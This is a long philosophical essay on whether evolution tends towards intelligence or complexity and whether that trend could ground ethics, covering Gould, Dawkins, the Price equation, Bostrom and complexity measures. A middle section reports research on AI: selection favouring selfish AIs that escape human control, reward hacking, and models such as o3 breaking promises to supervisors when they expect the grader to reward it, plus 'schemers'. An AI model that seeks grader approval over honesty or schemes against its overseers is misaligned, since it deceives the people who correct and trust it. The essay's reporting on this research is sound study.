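In *Human Chauvinism* (1997), a review of Gould's *Full House*, the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that Gould had made progress easy to dismiss by defining it badly. Dawkins agreed that we should not measure progress by how closely a creature resembles us. He proposed that a lineage makes progress when it becomes better adapted to its own way of life by accumulating features that work together. For example, a lens is most useful to an animal that also has a retina and nerves to carry the signal.

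Evolutionary arms races can keep such improvement going for a long time. Faster cheetahs catch more gazelles, so the gazelles that survive to breed tend to be faster, which favours still faster cheetahs. Prey keep getting harder to catch, whereas the climate may fluctuate in no consistent direction. Some arms races probably favour intelligence, for example where apes compete by outwitting one another.

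Dawkins is right that unbiased steps would be very unlikely to build an eye. Gould could accept this, because he agreed that natural selection adapts organisms to their surroundings. Peterson (2000), in *Whose Evolution?*, concludes that the two men differed mainly in emphasis, since Dawkins accepted that catastrophes and accidents have affected the history of life.

But progress in Dawkins's sense has no single destination. A tapeworm makes progress by evolving better hooks, and a fish in a dark cave may do so by losing its eyes and saving the energy they used. Arms races end when one side dies out or further improvement would do more harm than good. They need not leave either side better off. After thousands of generations of selection for speed, a gazelle may be in as much danger as its ancestors were and use more energy escaping.

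The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris offered a different reason to expect intelligence. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, although their last common ancestor had at most a much simpler organ for detecting light. The crab's flattened shape has evolved at least five times among crustaceans, though some lineages have lost it again. Crows and apes both make tools, after more than 300 million years of separate evolution. Conway Morris concluded that only a limited number of biological solutions work, and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

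Gould had argued the opposite. He thought that if we could rewind the history of life to the first animals and run it again, complex creatures would appear, but they would almost certainly not be human, and self-conscious creatures of any kind would be very unlikely. He pointed out that mammals might still be small animals hiding from dinosaurs if an asteroid or comet had missed the Earth.

Convergence counts against the strongest version of Gould's view, because some outcomes recur despite accidents. It is weaker evidence about human intelligence. Tool use has evolved several times, but only one lineage has built laboratories. We can't estimate the likelihood of that from a single success, especially since only a species that had succeeded could ask the question.

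### Was intelligence a series of lucky steps?

The physicist Brandon Carter tried to use timing to estimate how likely intelligent life is to evolve. Life took about four billion years to produce human beings, and the brightening Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. The two periods are surprisingly similar, since the rate at which brains evolve has no obvious connection with the rate at which stars age. In 1983 Carter suggested that intelligent life depends on one or more "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable. If so, intelligence would never evolve on most planets.

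On the few planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps tend to be spread across the whole habitable period. If there are *n* steps, the last happens on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through. With four hard steps, the last would therefore happen about four fifths of the way through, which is roughly when we appeared. Candidates for hard steps include the origins of life, cells with a nucleus, and language.

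Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright challenged this model in *Science Advances* in 2025. They argue that humans may have appeared late because the Earth was unsuitable earlier, for instance because the air contained too little oxygen for large, active animals. A step that seems to have happened only once may also be more likely than it looks. The first group to take it might have kept others from taking it later, or other groups might have taken it and died out without leaving a trace.

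If they are right, creatures like us may be a fairly predictable result once a planet has suitable conditions. But this would not be the kind of driven trend that the transhumanist argument depends on. Intelligence could be likely to arise somewhere in four billion years even if most lineages never moved towards it, just as a large lottery is likely to have a winner although almost every ticket loses.

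### Proposed laws of increasing complexity

Some researchers hope to find a law behind the apparent trend. Chorost (2012) described a small group who wanted to show that physics makes certain kinds of biological progress necessary. One trend he mentioned was the rise in the number of cell types, from one in single-celled organisms to 120 in mammals. McShea had warned that such counts may be biased in favor of vertebrates, because anatomists have studied them more closely and so have distinguished more of their cell types.

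In *Biology's First Law* (2010), McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed a "zero-force evolutionary law", which holds that complexity tends to increase when neither selection nor anything else acts on it. The pickets in a new fence are identical, but they come to differ over the years as one loses paint, another cracks and a third starts to rot. Repeated parts of an animal should likewise come to differ as they accumulate random mutations. If two identical parts each change by one unit, up or down at random, in every period, the average difference between them is about 11 units after 100 periods. With many parts, a return to uniformity is extremely unlikely because they would all have to drift back to the same state at once.

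The law goes further than Gould, since it predicts a bias towards complexity and not just a spread away from a minimum. Selection can overcome this bias, and we should expect it to do so often, because a body with legs of many different lengths would walk badly. The law also uses McShea's narrow sense of complexity, which is having different parts. An old fence is more complex than a new one by that measure, so greater complexity in this sense doesn't imply greater intelligence or better function.

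In 2023, Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a law that takes account of what things do. It uses functional information, which measures how rare it is for an arrangement of parts to perform a function at least as well as a given arrangement does. If *F* is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform at least that well, the functional information is −log₂ *F*. For example, if one RNA molecule in 1,024 binds a target firmly enough, the functional information is 10 bits. If the required grip is tighter and only about one molecule in a million achieves it, the functional information is about 20 bits. Under the proposed law, a system's functional information will increase if many of its arrangements undergo selection for one or more functions. Wong and colleagues meant the law to cover minerals and stars as well as living things.

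Critics object that nobody can calculate the functional information of a cell, let alone an animal, because this would require knowing how well an enormous number of alternatives would work. The result also depends on which function we choose. A molecule may be one in a million at binding one target and useless at binding another, so an organism has no single score that could go up. The law may also be trivial, since selecting the arrangements that work best leaves rarer ones. Even if the law is true and informative, it does not favour intelligence over any other function, since a virus that becomes better at infecting people gains functional information too.

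A more recent proposal doesn't require choosing a function. Okamoto (2026), in *On the Arrow of Time and Organized Complexity in the Universe*, defines a thing's organised complexity, roughly, as the length of the shortest description from which one could simulate it, including any randomness in it. Pure noise scores very low because "toss a coin each time" is a short description, while a living body scores high. He hypothesises that in systems with plenty of free energy, such as the Earth's biosphere, every moment in a certain period is followed at some point by a moment when organised complexity is greater.

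That claim is cautious because it allows complexity to fall and sets no limit on how long the recovery takes. A decline of a hundred million years would be consistent with it. The hypothesis also applies to the biosphere as a whole. A forest that gains a thousand beetle species may need a longer description, although no animal in it has become more intelligent.

### What if the trend were real?

Even if researchers proved a driven trend towards intelligence in most animal lineages, they would establish only the first step of the transhumanist argument, and we would have no more reason than before to accept its bridge premise. There is already good evidence of a driven trend towards larger size in marine animals. Their average volume has increased 150-fold, which drift can't explain, yet nobody concludes that we have a duty to breed larger marine animals. A transhumanist may answer that intelligence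 is valuable and size is not, but that answer doesn't rest on evidence of an evolutionary trend.

The cause of the trend would also matter. In the crustacean study, groups that died out tended to have less differentiated limbs than their contemporaries. If a trend towards intelligence came partly from extinction, one way to continue it would be to let the less intelligent species die. Few people who admire the trend would want that, so they must have some standard for deciding which parts of the process to keep.

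A proven trend would still help us make forecasts. It would give us more reason to expect intelligent life on other planets, and another intelligent species on this one if humans died out. Someone who already valued intelligence might then worry less about its future, but if Gould was right, she should worry more, because minds like ours might never evolve here again.

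## What would we pursue if we adopted natural selection's standard?

Natural selection favours reproductive success by definition, so someone who accepts the bridge premise could aim at that instead of relying on the doubtful claim that evolution tends towards intelligence. No fossil discovery could then show that she was wrong about what selection favours. But reproductive success has little to do with what most people want from enhancement, and often conflicts with what they want.

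### The Price equation

George Price, an American working in London around 1970, found a short equation for how any trait changes in a population from one generation to the next:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) + E(*w*ᵢ Δ*z*ᵢ)

- *z*ᵢ is the amount of the trait that individual *i* has. *z̄* is the average among the parents, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average between the parents and their offspring.
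- *w*ᵢ is the number of offspring that individual *i* leaves, and *w̄* is the average number.
- Cov(*w*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) is the covariance of offspring and trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. To calculate it, multiply *w*ᵢ by *z*ᵢ for each individual, average the results, and subtract *w̄* times *z̄*.
- Δ*z*ᵢ is the difference between individual *i* and its own offspring, on average. E means the average over all the parents.

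Suppose that 100 creatures in a population cooperate and another 100 do not. Each reproduces alone, and its young behave as it does. Cooperators leave one offspring each because they spend effort on others, and non-cooperators leave three. If we score cooperators 1 and the rest 0, the average score *z̄* is 0.5 and the average number of offspring *w̄* is 2. Multiplying each creature's number of offspring by its score gives 1 for cooperators and 0 for the others, which averages 0.5. Subtracting 2 × 0.5 gives a covariance of −0.5. The last term is zero because the young behave as their parents do. So 2Δ*z̄* = −0.5, and the share of cooperators falls by 0.25, from 50% to 25%. Counting the offspring gives the same result, with 100 cooperators among 400 creatures. The share falls to 10% in the next generation and to under 4% in the one after.

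The last term matters when offspring differ from their parents. If neighbours taught a third of the non-cooperators' young to cooperate, the term would be 0.5 × 3 × ⅓ = 0.5, which would cancel the covariance and keep the share of cooperators at 50%. Teaching can therefore preserve a trait that selection is removing, and a person who wanted whatever selection favours would have a reason to stop the teaching.

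If cooperators left three offspring and the others one, the covariance would be +0.5 and cooperation would rise to 75%. The same arithmetic applies to cruelty or toe length. None of the symbols represents whether a trait is good for its owner or for anyone else. Selection spreads whatever traits are associated with having more offspring in a given environment, so anyone who adopts its standard has to promote cooperation in some environments and cheating in others.

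### Lost organs, harmful genes and extinction

*Sacculina* is a barnacle that lives in crabs. Its larva swims with jointed limbs, but the adult has no limbs and no gut, and grows through the crab's body as a mass of threads. It sterilises the crab, which then tends the parasite's eggs as if they were its own. The barnacle's ancestors could do more than it can, but selection favoured the loss of those abilities. An enhancement programme that aimed at fitness might likewise remove abilities instead of improving them.

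A gene can spread even when it harms the animals that carry it. Some house mice have a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which damages the sperm that lack it. A male with one copy of an ordinary gene variant passes it to about half of his young, but a male with one copy of the *t* haplotype often passes it to 90% or more. Males with two copies are sterile, and many versions kill embryos that inherit two copies.

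Selection within a population can also destroy it. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs out of food, many thousands of cells gather into a mound, where some turn into tough spores and most of the others die. Some mutant strains build mounds poorly but produce more than their share of the spores when mixed with normal cells. In laboratory cultures, such strains have spread until too few builders were left and the whole population died out. The imaginary cooperators' population could collapse in a similar way. If it needed a fifth of its members to maintain a dam, the dam would fail after two generations, even though selection had favoured non-cooperators throughout.

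A defender may reply that extinct populations leave no offspring, so we should aim at long-run reproductive success. But she must then choose how long a period to consider, and whether to count copies of a gene, the descendants of an individual or the survival of a population. The *t* haplotype does well by the first measure but is bad for the mice. Selection can act at more than one level, so appealing to it doesn't settle which measure to use. If she chooses survival over hundreds of millions of years, she should probably rank bacteria above anything with a brain.

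### The man at the sperm bank

Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best by donating as much sperm as he could to sperm banks. Few men try this, because most people have no great desire for reproductive success as such. They want to have sex and raise children, and before modern contraception those desires were usually enough to produce descendants.

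If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive aversion to birth control, unless a culture that favoured large families spread first. Genetic engineers who took fitness as their goal could try to produce the same aversion sooner, though it would make nobody wiser or healthier. Judged by fitness, some of the most successful men of the past century were fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm on patients and fathered dozens of children. Even eugenicists were using some other measure of fitness when they complained that the "unfit" had too many children.

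### Competition without enjoyment

Bostrom also criticises a view of the future that he calls Panglossian, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has already produced consciousness, language and reason, so we can trust it to keep producing good things. He describes two futures in which complexity continues to grow while the things we value disappear.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people run their minds as software, which he calls uploading. Uploads can copy themselves and rent parts of other minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module, and later rents others to handle language and even personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. Eventually there may be only specialised modules and enormous combinations of them, none of them conscious. Bostrom's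 objection is that nobody would be left to benefit from all the wealth and technology, not that machines would have replaced biological humans.

In the other future, the workers are still conscious but never do anything for its own sake. Friendship, games and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least came from traits that did. They might not help a software mind, in which case selection would favour minds that do nothing but dull work.

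This could happen quickly. If one upload in a million gave up all leisure and so gained the same 10% advantage as the dark moths in the earlier example, its descendants would match the rest in number after about 145 rounds of copying, or under five months at one round a day. Bostrom adds that a population of uploads could grow faster than any economy, driving average income down until frequent copying becomes impossible. At that income, hardly anyone could afford leisure.

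Bostrom doubts that play's possible usefulness as a signal would be enough to preserve it. A joke may show that the speaker is clever, much as a peacock's tail shows peahens that he is healthy enough to grow one. But many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without sex. An auditor might also inspect a mind directly, as a lender checks bank statements and ignores the borrower's expensive watch. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as those of the Kwakiutl chiefs he mentions, who competed for status by destroying accumulated wealth.

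Enjoyment may also make minds work better, as curiosity seems to do for scientists, and Bostrom has no evidence that joyless minds would be more efficient. But he claims only that we lack good grounds for confidence that they won't win. For this, his scenarios need only be reasonably likely, and the sperm-bank case already shows that what we enjoy can differ from what increases our fitness.

Agents who care about the future could also work as hard as their rivals and postpone their pleasures until the competition ends. Bostrom accepts that some might survive this way, but they might have to suppress their inclinations forever. He thinks they would have a better chance if advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Some of those who enjoy life might then join the winning side and be protected by it.

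His own remedy is to change which traits are fit, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives. A country that did this alone would fall behind its competitors, so he thinks the remedy would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Ending competition would remove the pressure towards joyless work, but it would also remove one of the ways that people get rid of bad governments. He counts a world dictatorship as one possible singleton, and a bad one without rivals could last a very long time.

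Someone who has adopted natural selection's standard should see no problem for the remedy to solve, because if joyless minds reproduce faster, she ought to want them. Bostrom answers that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good.

### Would selection make AI selfish?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection operates on any systems that vary and compete, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. On this argument, the most successful AI agents would tend to pursue their own interests with little regard for ours. If they were also more intelligent than we are, we could lose control of the future.

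AI systems arguably meet the conditions for natural selection, since companies make many versions, keep those that do well, and base new ones on them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates this argument and defines a "selfish" trait as one that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. If an AI helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that people understand less well, this counts as selfish because it reduces human control, even if the AI has no selfish motive. The engineers may be delighted with the result, and a company that refused such help might lose customers to one that accepted it.

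The argument's weak point is the inference that selection produces selfishness. Dog breeders also select, and they have produced docile dogs. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection among AI agents that users reward. All copies of an agent inherit the same policy for choosing between two objectives, such as finishing a task and respecting a restriction. The copies all face the same conditions at once, so if every copy makes a choice that users don't reward, the line dies out.

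Suppose, as a simple case, that users reward finishing the task in 80% of rounds and restraint in the other 20%, and that only the copies that made the rewarded choice leave successors. A line that always finished the task would end the first time users rewarded restraint. If a fraction *f* of a line's copies finishes the task in each round, its long-run growth per round is proportional to *f*^0.8 × (1 − *f*)^0.2, which is greatest when *f* is 0.8. Selection therefore favours a line that divides its behaviour in the same proportions as the users' rewards. That behaviour isn't selfish, but it is only as good as the users' judgement.

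In the model, the users' rewards are fixed, so the agents can't influence them. Hendrycks is concerned about agents that could influence what people reward, or manage without those rewards. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will keep control of the conditions under which AIs spread.

Hendrycks is probably right that AIs will undergo selection, even though software can be copied exactly. Selection requires variation, and Bostrom thinks that error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate random copying mistakes. But he points out that learning and new combinations of parts would still produce unexpected variants, and AI companies make new versions on purpose. Whether selection will favour selfish AIs depends on who is selecting and what they select for.

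### How training produces aims that nobody chose

Something like selection also goes on inside the training of a single model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a rule for this that resembles the equations biologists use for competing types:

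Δ*π* = *η* × *π* × *f* + noise

Here *π* is the probability that the model gives a certain response to a question, and Δ*π* is the change in that probability after one step of training. The learning rate, *η*, sets the size of the step. The factor *f* measures how strongly the rewards in that step favour the response and others related to it. Apart from the noise, the change is proportional to *π*, so rewards cannot make a response more common if the model never gives it, just as selection cannot spread a mutation that no animal has.

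The rule describes behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different aims. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right through the level instead. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 training sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the features that stood out in training drove what the agents later pursued.

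Large language models can pick up a more worrying aim, the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a boat-racing agent that hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect points, but had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, might behave perfectly because it expects the grader to catch any cheating.

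When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that cares about the developers' wishes. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

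The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

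The researchers found a similar trend, which varied in strength, in 14 coding tests where the invented preferences concerned harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, but their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

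Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, so it casts little doubt on the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the particular training.

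Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. They tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose an AI model makes 1,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets practised about ten times. The habit of working out what the grader will reward could improve with all 1,000 attempts, if the skill carries over between tasks, so it can overtake the tricks even if it starts out rare. Some of the toy model's assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task's own tricks never helps an AI model that also reasons about the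 grader. One reader also commented that arithmetic carries over to many tasks without being reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour useful general skills as well as troubling ones.

### Where the likeness to natural selection fails

Unlike an organism under natural selection, a model in training has no offspring. The algorithm adjusts one network in a direction calculated to increase reward, whereas mutations arise whether or not they would help. A reward on one task can also change behaviour on many others. A strategy can improve with practice while it spreads, but a dark moth does not become darker when birds overlook it.

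Training also doesn't have to produce a desire for reward, just as natural selection didn't give people a desire for offspring. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* estimates how strongly training favours a pattern of thought from how much the resulting actions help that pattern influence the AI's later behaviour. Several kinds of motive can do equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists AIs that want such influence or something close to it, such as reward; "schemers", which want something the influence would bring; and AIs with a jumble of other motives that happen to produce the right behaviour. Human beings are most like the last kind. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post, acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motives, as they sometimes change ours.

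Another difference is that people decide what a grader rewards, whereas nobody decided what birds should eat. Developers can reward honesty, penalise cheating or stop the training, so they have a chance to choose a model's aims, though they could still fail. Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model already seeks reward, training it to behave better may only teach it what the new grader rewards.

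## Is greater complexity good in itself?

Complexity looks like a better aim than reproductive success. People value many complex things, such as rainforests, symphonies and one another, but nobody values a germ for reproducing quickly. Vidal and Delahaye (2019), in *Universal Ethics*, offer the most exact version of this idea. They argue that organised complexity has value for its own sake, wherever it occurs. They want an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, including a robot or an extraterrestrial. It should explain why a symphony has value and help us judge whether it would be wrong to wipe out the life on a newly discovered planet. They think an ethics centred on human beings can't settle such questions.

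### Measuring complexity by work

Vidal and Delahaye use two measures from theoretical computer science. Both apply to strings of 0s and 1s, a form that any digital record can take, including a photograph or a genome. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Its *logical depth*, a measure that the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is the time that this shortest program takes to run. Three strings of a million digits show the difference:

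| String | Shortest program | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 0, repeated | "Print 0 a million times" | Very low | Low |
| The results of a million coin tosses | "Print", followed by the whole string | Very high | Low |
| The first million digits of π | A formula for π and an instruction to stop after a million digits | Very low | High |

The coin tosses have the highest Kolmogorov complexity because they contain no pattern that would allow a shorter program. But nobody would call them organised, so Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure here. Depth is a better measure because a computer can print the first two strings about as fast as it can write, but has to calculate the digits of π. With simple methods, calculating twice as many digits takes about four times as much work.

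Bennett treats depth as evidence of a long history. The shortest program that prints an object is like the object's most economical explanation, so its running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. Defining depth as this running time has a weakness, because a slightly longer program might run much faster. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) therefore calls an object *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than *d* steps could be compressed by at least *s* bits. He compares those surplus bits to ad hoc assumptions in a scientific theory. Each bit halves the plausibility of the quick explanation, so twenty make it about a million times less plausible.

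Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", under which a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. For example, sterile broth will not fill with bacteria in a few days unless at least one bacterium gets in.

No program can calculate the depth of every string. Proving that a string is deep takes enormous effort, and proving that one is shallow is impossible. Vidal and Delahaye reply that Kolmogorov complexity has the same defect and that people still use approximations of it, for instance to filter spam. This is a reasonable answer to a practical worry, though estimating the depth of a person or a forest is still a long way off.

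### Preserve, augment and promote

Vidal and Delahaye set out three imperatives. The first is to *preserve* organised complexity, for instance by protecting rare species and backing up data. The second is to *augment* it by creating more. The third is to *recursively promote* it, which means supporting whatever preserves or augments it, and whatever supports that in turn. For example, a composer who writes a piece augments complexity. A recording helps preserve the piece, a library protects the recording, and a government may collect taxes to pay for libraries. A library's burglar alarm is quite simple, so most of its value is instrumental.

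These imperatives amount to an explicit bridge premise. Vidal and Delahaye can also present them as a claim about which things are good, which avoids Moore's objection to defining "good". They believe that evolution produces richer structures over long periods, but their premise, like the premise that intelligence is good, doesn't depend on whether it does.

Vidal and Delahaye leave open how to add up complexity across people, countries or planets, and list five possibilities. Suppose two regions have depths of 100 and 10, in arbitrary units, and we can raise either the first to 130 or the second to 20. Raising the first gives the larger sum, 140 against 120, and the higher maximum. Raising the second gives the higher minimum and the larger product, 2,000 against 1,300. The fifth possibility is to measure the depth of everything taken together, which depends on how much the regions have in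 common. They point out that anyone who wants to maximise happiness faces a similar choice. They are right, but this means we can't use their measure to settle policy without a further view about fairness.

Their replies to classical moral problems depend on all three imperatives. A murderer is a complex organism, but he has destroyed another one and may disrupt the society around him, so they would neither free nor execute him. They would compare a dictatorship with a democracy by how much complexity each can preserve and create. They say we should prefer totalitarian societies if those did better, but they think democracies are much more favourable to art, science and human flourishing. A utilitarian's support for democracy also depends on evidence, but a utilitarian would at least count the misery of the dictator's prisoners directly.

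Applied strictly, the theory would also make a genius more valuable than an average person. Vidal and Delahaye answer that we generally regard all human lives as equal in value, and that equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and social efficiency. These are reasons to treat people as equals, but they don't show that people are equal by the standard of depth.

### Digits, ledgers and pain

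If depth has value for its own sake, then a computer that spends the night calculating new digits of π improves the world a little, even if nobody looks at them. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that this improvement is negligible compared with the value of a living thing, which carries the results of billions of years of evolution. But they would still have to prefer leaving the computer running to switching it off, if the electricity had no other use.

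Vidal and Delahaye allow people to delete data that are easy to reconstruct. Mathematicians in the nineteenth century had good reason to keep long tables of prime numbers, but modern algorithms have made the tables clutter. Deleting them seems sensible, yet their depth has not changed, because the shortest program for such a table takes as many steps as it ever did. The advice to delete the tables depends on how easily *we* can replace them, not on their depth. Vidal and Delahaye could appeal to their third imperative and say that clutter slows the creation of new complexity, but they would then need to show that the new complexity is worth more than the old.

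Bitcoin is one of their examples. Its ledger records payments in batches, and to add a batch, computers compete to find a number that solves a puzzle. Finding the number takes a vast amount of guessing, but anyone can check it quickly. The shortest program that produces the ledger would leave these numbers out and search for them again, which would take an enormous number of steps, so the ledger is deep. Vidal and Delahaye say that this depth makes the ledger almost impossible to falsify and links depth with intrinsic value in practice. But security is valuable because it is useful to people who own bitcoins, so its value is instrumental. If twice as many computers compete, Bitcoin makes the puzzle about twice as hard, and each batch adds about twice as much depth without recording any more payments. The extra depth doesn't seem to improve anything except security.

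Pain is a more serious problem. In this theory, hurting someone is bad because it makes her less effective or damages her structure, and happiness is worth promoting largely because happy people thrive and build things. But a patient could wake in agony during a successful operation, unable to move, then be given a drug that erases all trace of the experience, and recover fully. Her body and memories would be the same as if she had slept, so the theory gives no reason to regret the agony. It might even imply that the agony was better, since a waking mind probably has more structure than an unconscious one.

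Bennett suggested complexity as a measure of good in a talk to users of powerful computers, and raised some of the difficulties himself. One was that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. In *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) answered that we should average over the weapon's consequences, because the Hiroshima bomb destroyed thoughts, relationships and artefacts that nobody could recover from the rubble. This answer gives the right verdict, but it omits the suffering of the people who were burned. He thought that an ethics based on mathematics was possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people.

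### A second copy of a person

Copying a book hardly changes depth, because a program that can print it once needs only a short extra instruction to print it again. By this measure, two identical books are worth barely more than one, which fits the common view that burning a spare copy matters less than burning the last one. Bennett saw that the same reasoning could make the happiness of many people worth little more than the happiness of one, which we would like to believe is false. He replied that human experiences differ so much that they scarcely overlap.

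This reply works for everyone alive today, including identical twins, but it would fail if someone copied one of the uploads Bostrom imagined, which are minds run as software. If both copies were then tortured in exactly the same way, two minds would suffer, but the second would add almost nothing to the total depth.

Vidal and Delahaye could avoid this result by adding up the depth of each component separately, which would count both uploads in full. But this would also count two identical books in full, so a warehouse with a million copies of one novel would be worth a million times as much as a single copy. We can treat the two cases differently because an upload may be able to suffer and a book can't, but depth does not measure that difference.

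A member of Bennett's audience asked whether beavers do great evil when they fell trees, if every tree is unique. Bennett guessed that the individuality of experience fades somewhere below humans and above bacteria. He was probably right to focus on experience, but a tree's rings and scars can record a long and unique history whether or not the tree experiences anything.

### Energy instead of computation

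Other writers have looked for a universal standard in physics. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed an "energetic imperative" in 1912, and *thermoethics* develops the idea that we should make good use of free energy and avoid needless waste and disorder. Physicists measure disorder by entropy, which cannot decrease in a closed system according to the second law of thermodynamics. In *Xenology*, a study of possible extraterrestrial life, Freitas (1979) wrote that all living beings should minimise the total entropy of the universe, or maximise "negentropy", its opposite. He derived three rules from this, in order of priority: (1) don't destroy, (2) preserve, and (3) create.

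Freitas therefore supplies a bridge premise, which he supports by saying that life builds order and calling this the "mission of life". Even if living things do build order, that doesn't make it their mission, just as rusting isn't the mission of iron. His premise also fits poorly with physics, because living things create order inside themselves by producing more disorder outside, as when a person eats a meal and gives off heat. Composing a symphony therefore increases total entropy, so someone who wanted only to keep total entropy low might do better not to compose one.

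Freitas's rules for dealing with other species are alarming. He held that beings with more negentropy have greater rights and deeper responsibilities. *Xenology* compares a human being with a tree that uses about the same power, roughly a hundred watts, but processes information at least ten billion times more slowly. Humans therefore rank above trees, but a sufficiently advanced alien would rank above humans. Under Freitas's "Rule of Submission", every race should willingly submit to what a more negentropic race does to it if the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. The victims' consent and pain matter only if they affect that balance.

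The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by *energy rate density*, the energy that flows through a system per second for each unit of its mass. By his averages, this is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 0.09 for plants, 4 for animals and 50 for human society. The Sun is far more powerful than a mouse, but it is so heavy that the mouse uses thousands of times more energy per kilogram.

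Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, presents rising complexity as a trend. He writes that complex systems evolve "uncaringly", that nothing in the process points towards humanity, and that no evidence shows we are its culmination. He hopes the study of cosmic evolution might help guide human affairs, but a rising series of numbers contains no premise linking facts to values, and he doesn't derive one from it.

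The measure would also make a poor aim. Vidal and Delahaye object that a painting would have no complexity by this measure, because no energy flows through it. They add that a modern microprocessor can do about a million times as many operations per unit of energy as one made forty years earlier, which a measure of energy alone misses. If two computers have the same mass and do the same work, the one that uses more energy scores higher.

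Bennett's example of bacteria in a flask shows that free energy and organised complexity can change by very different amounts. Adding one bacterium to sterile broth hardly changes the free energy in the flask but greatly increases its organised complexity. As the bacteria multiply, they use up a large amount of free energy but add little complexity, because they are nearly identical.

### The thermodynamics of effective accelerationism

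The founders of e/acc rely on *dissipative adaptation*, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. In their account, matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* presents replication, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this tendency. This describes a trend, and the founders add the bridge premise when they say that people should help the process accelerate.

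England's result is more limited. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique that accepts his derivation, explains that it compares the chances of two possible later states of a system. The system must exchange heat with its surroundings and receive energy from outside that can do work. A state is more likely if it has these features:

- It is closer to thermal equilibrium.
- The change that led to it is easier to reverse.
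- The system turns more work into heat on the way there.
- That amount of heat varies less between the possible routes.

More dissipation therefore makes a state more likely only if the other three are equal. The result also does not apply to the universe as a whole, which has no known outside source of energy. Even on a planet, it does not show whether life will appear. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it is lifeless. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on bare rock or passes through a forest and the organisms that feed on it.

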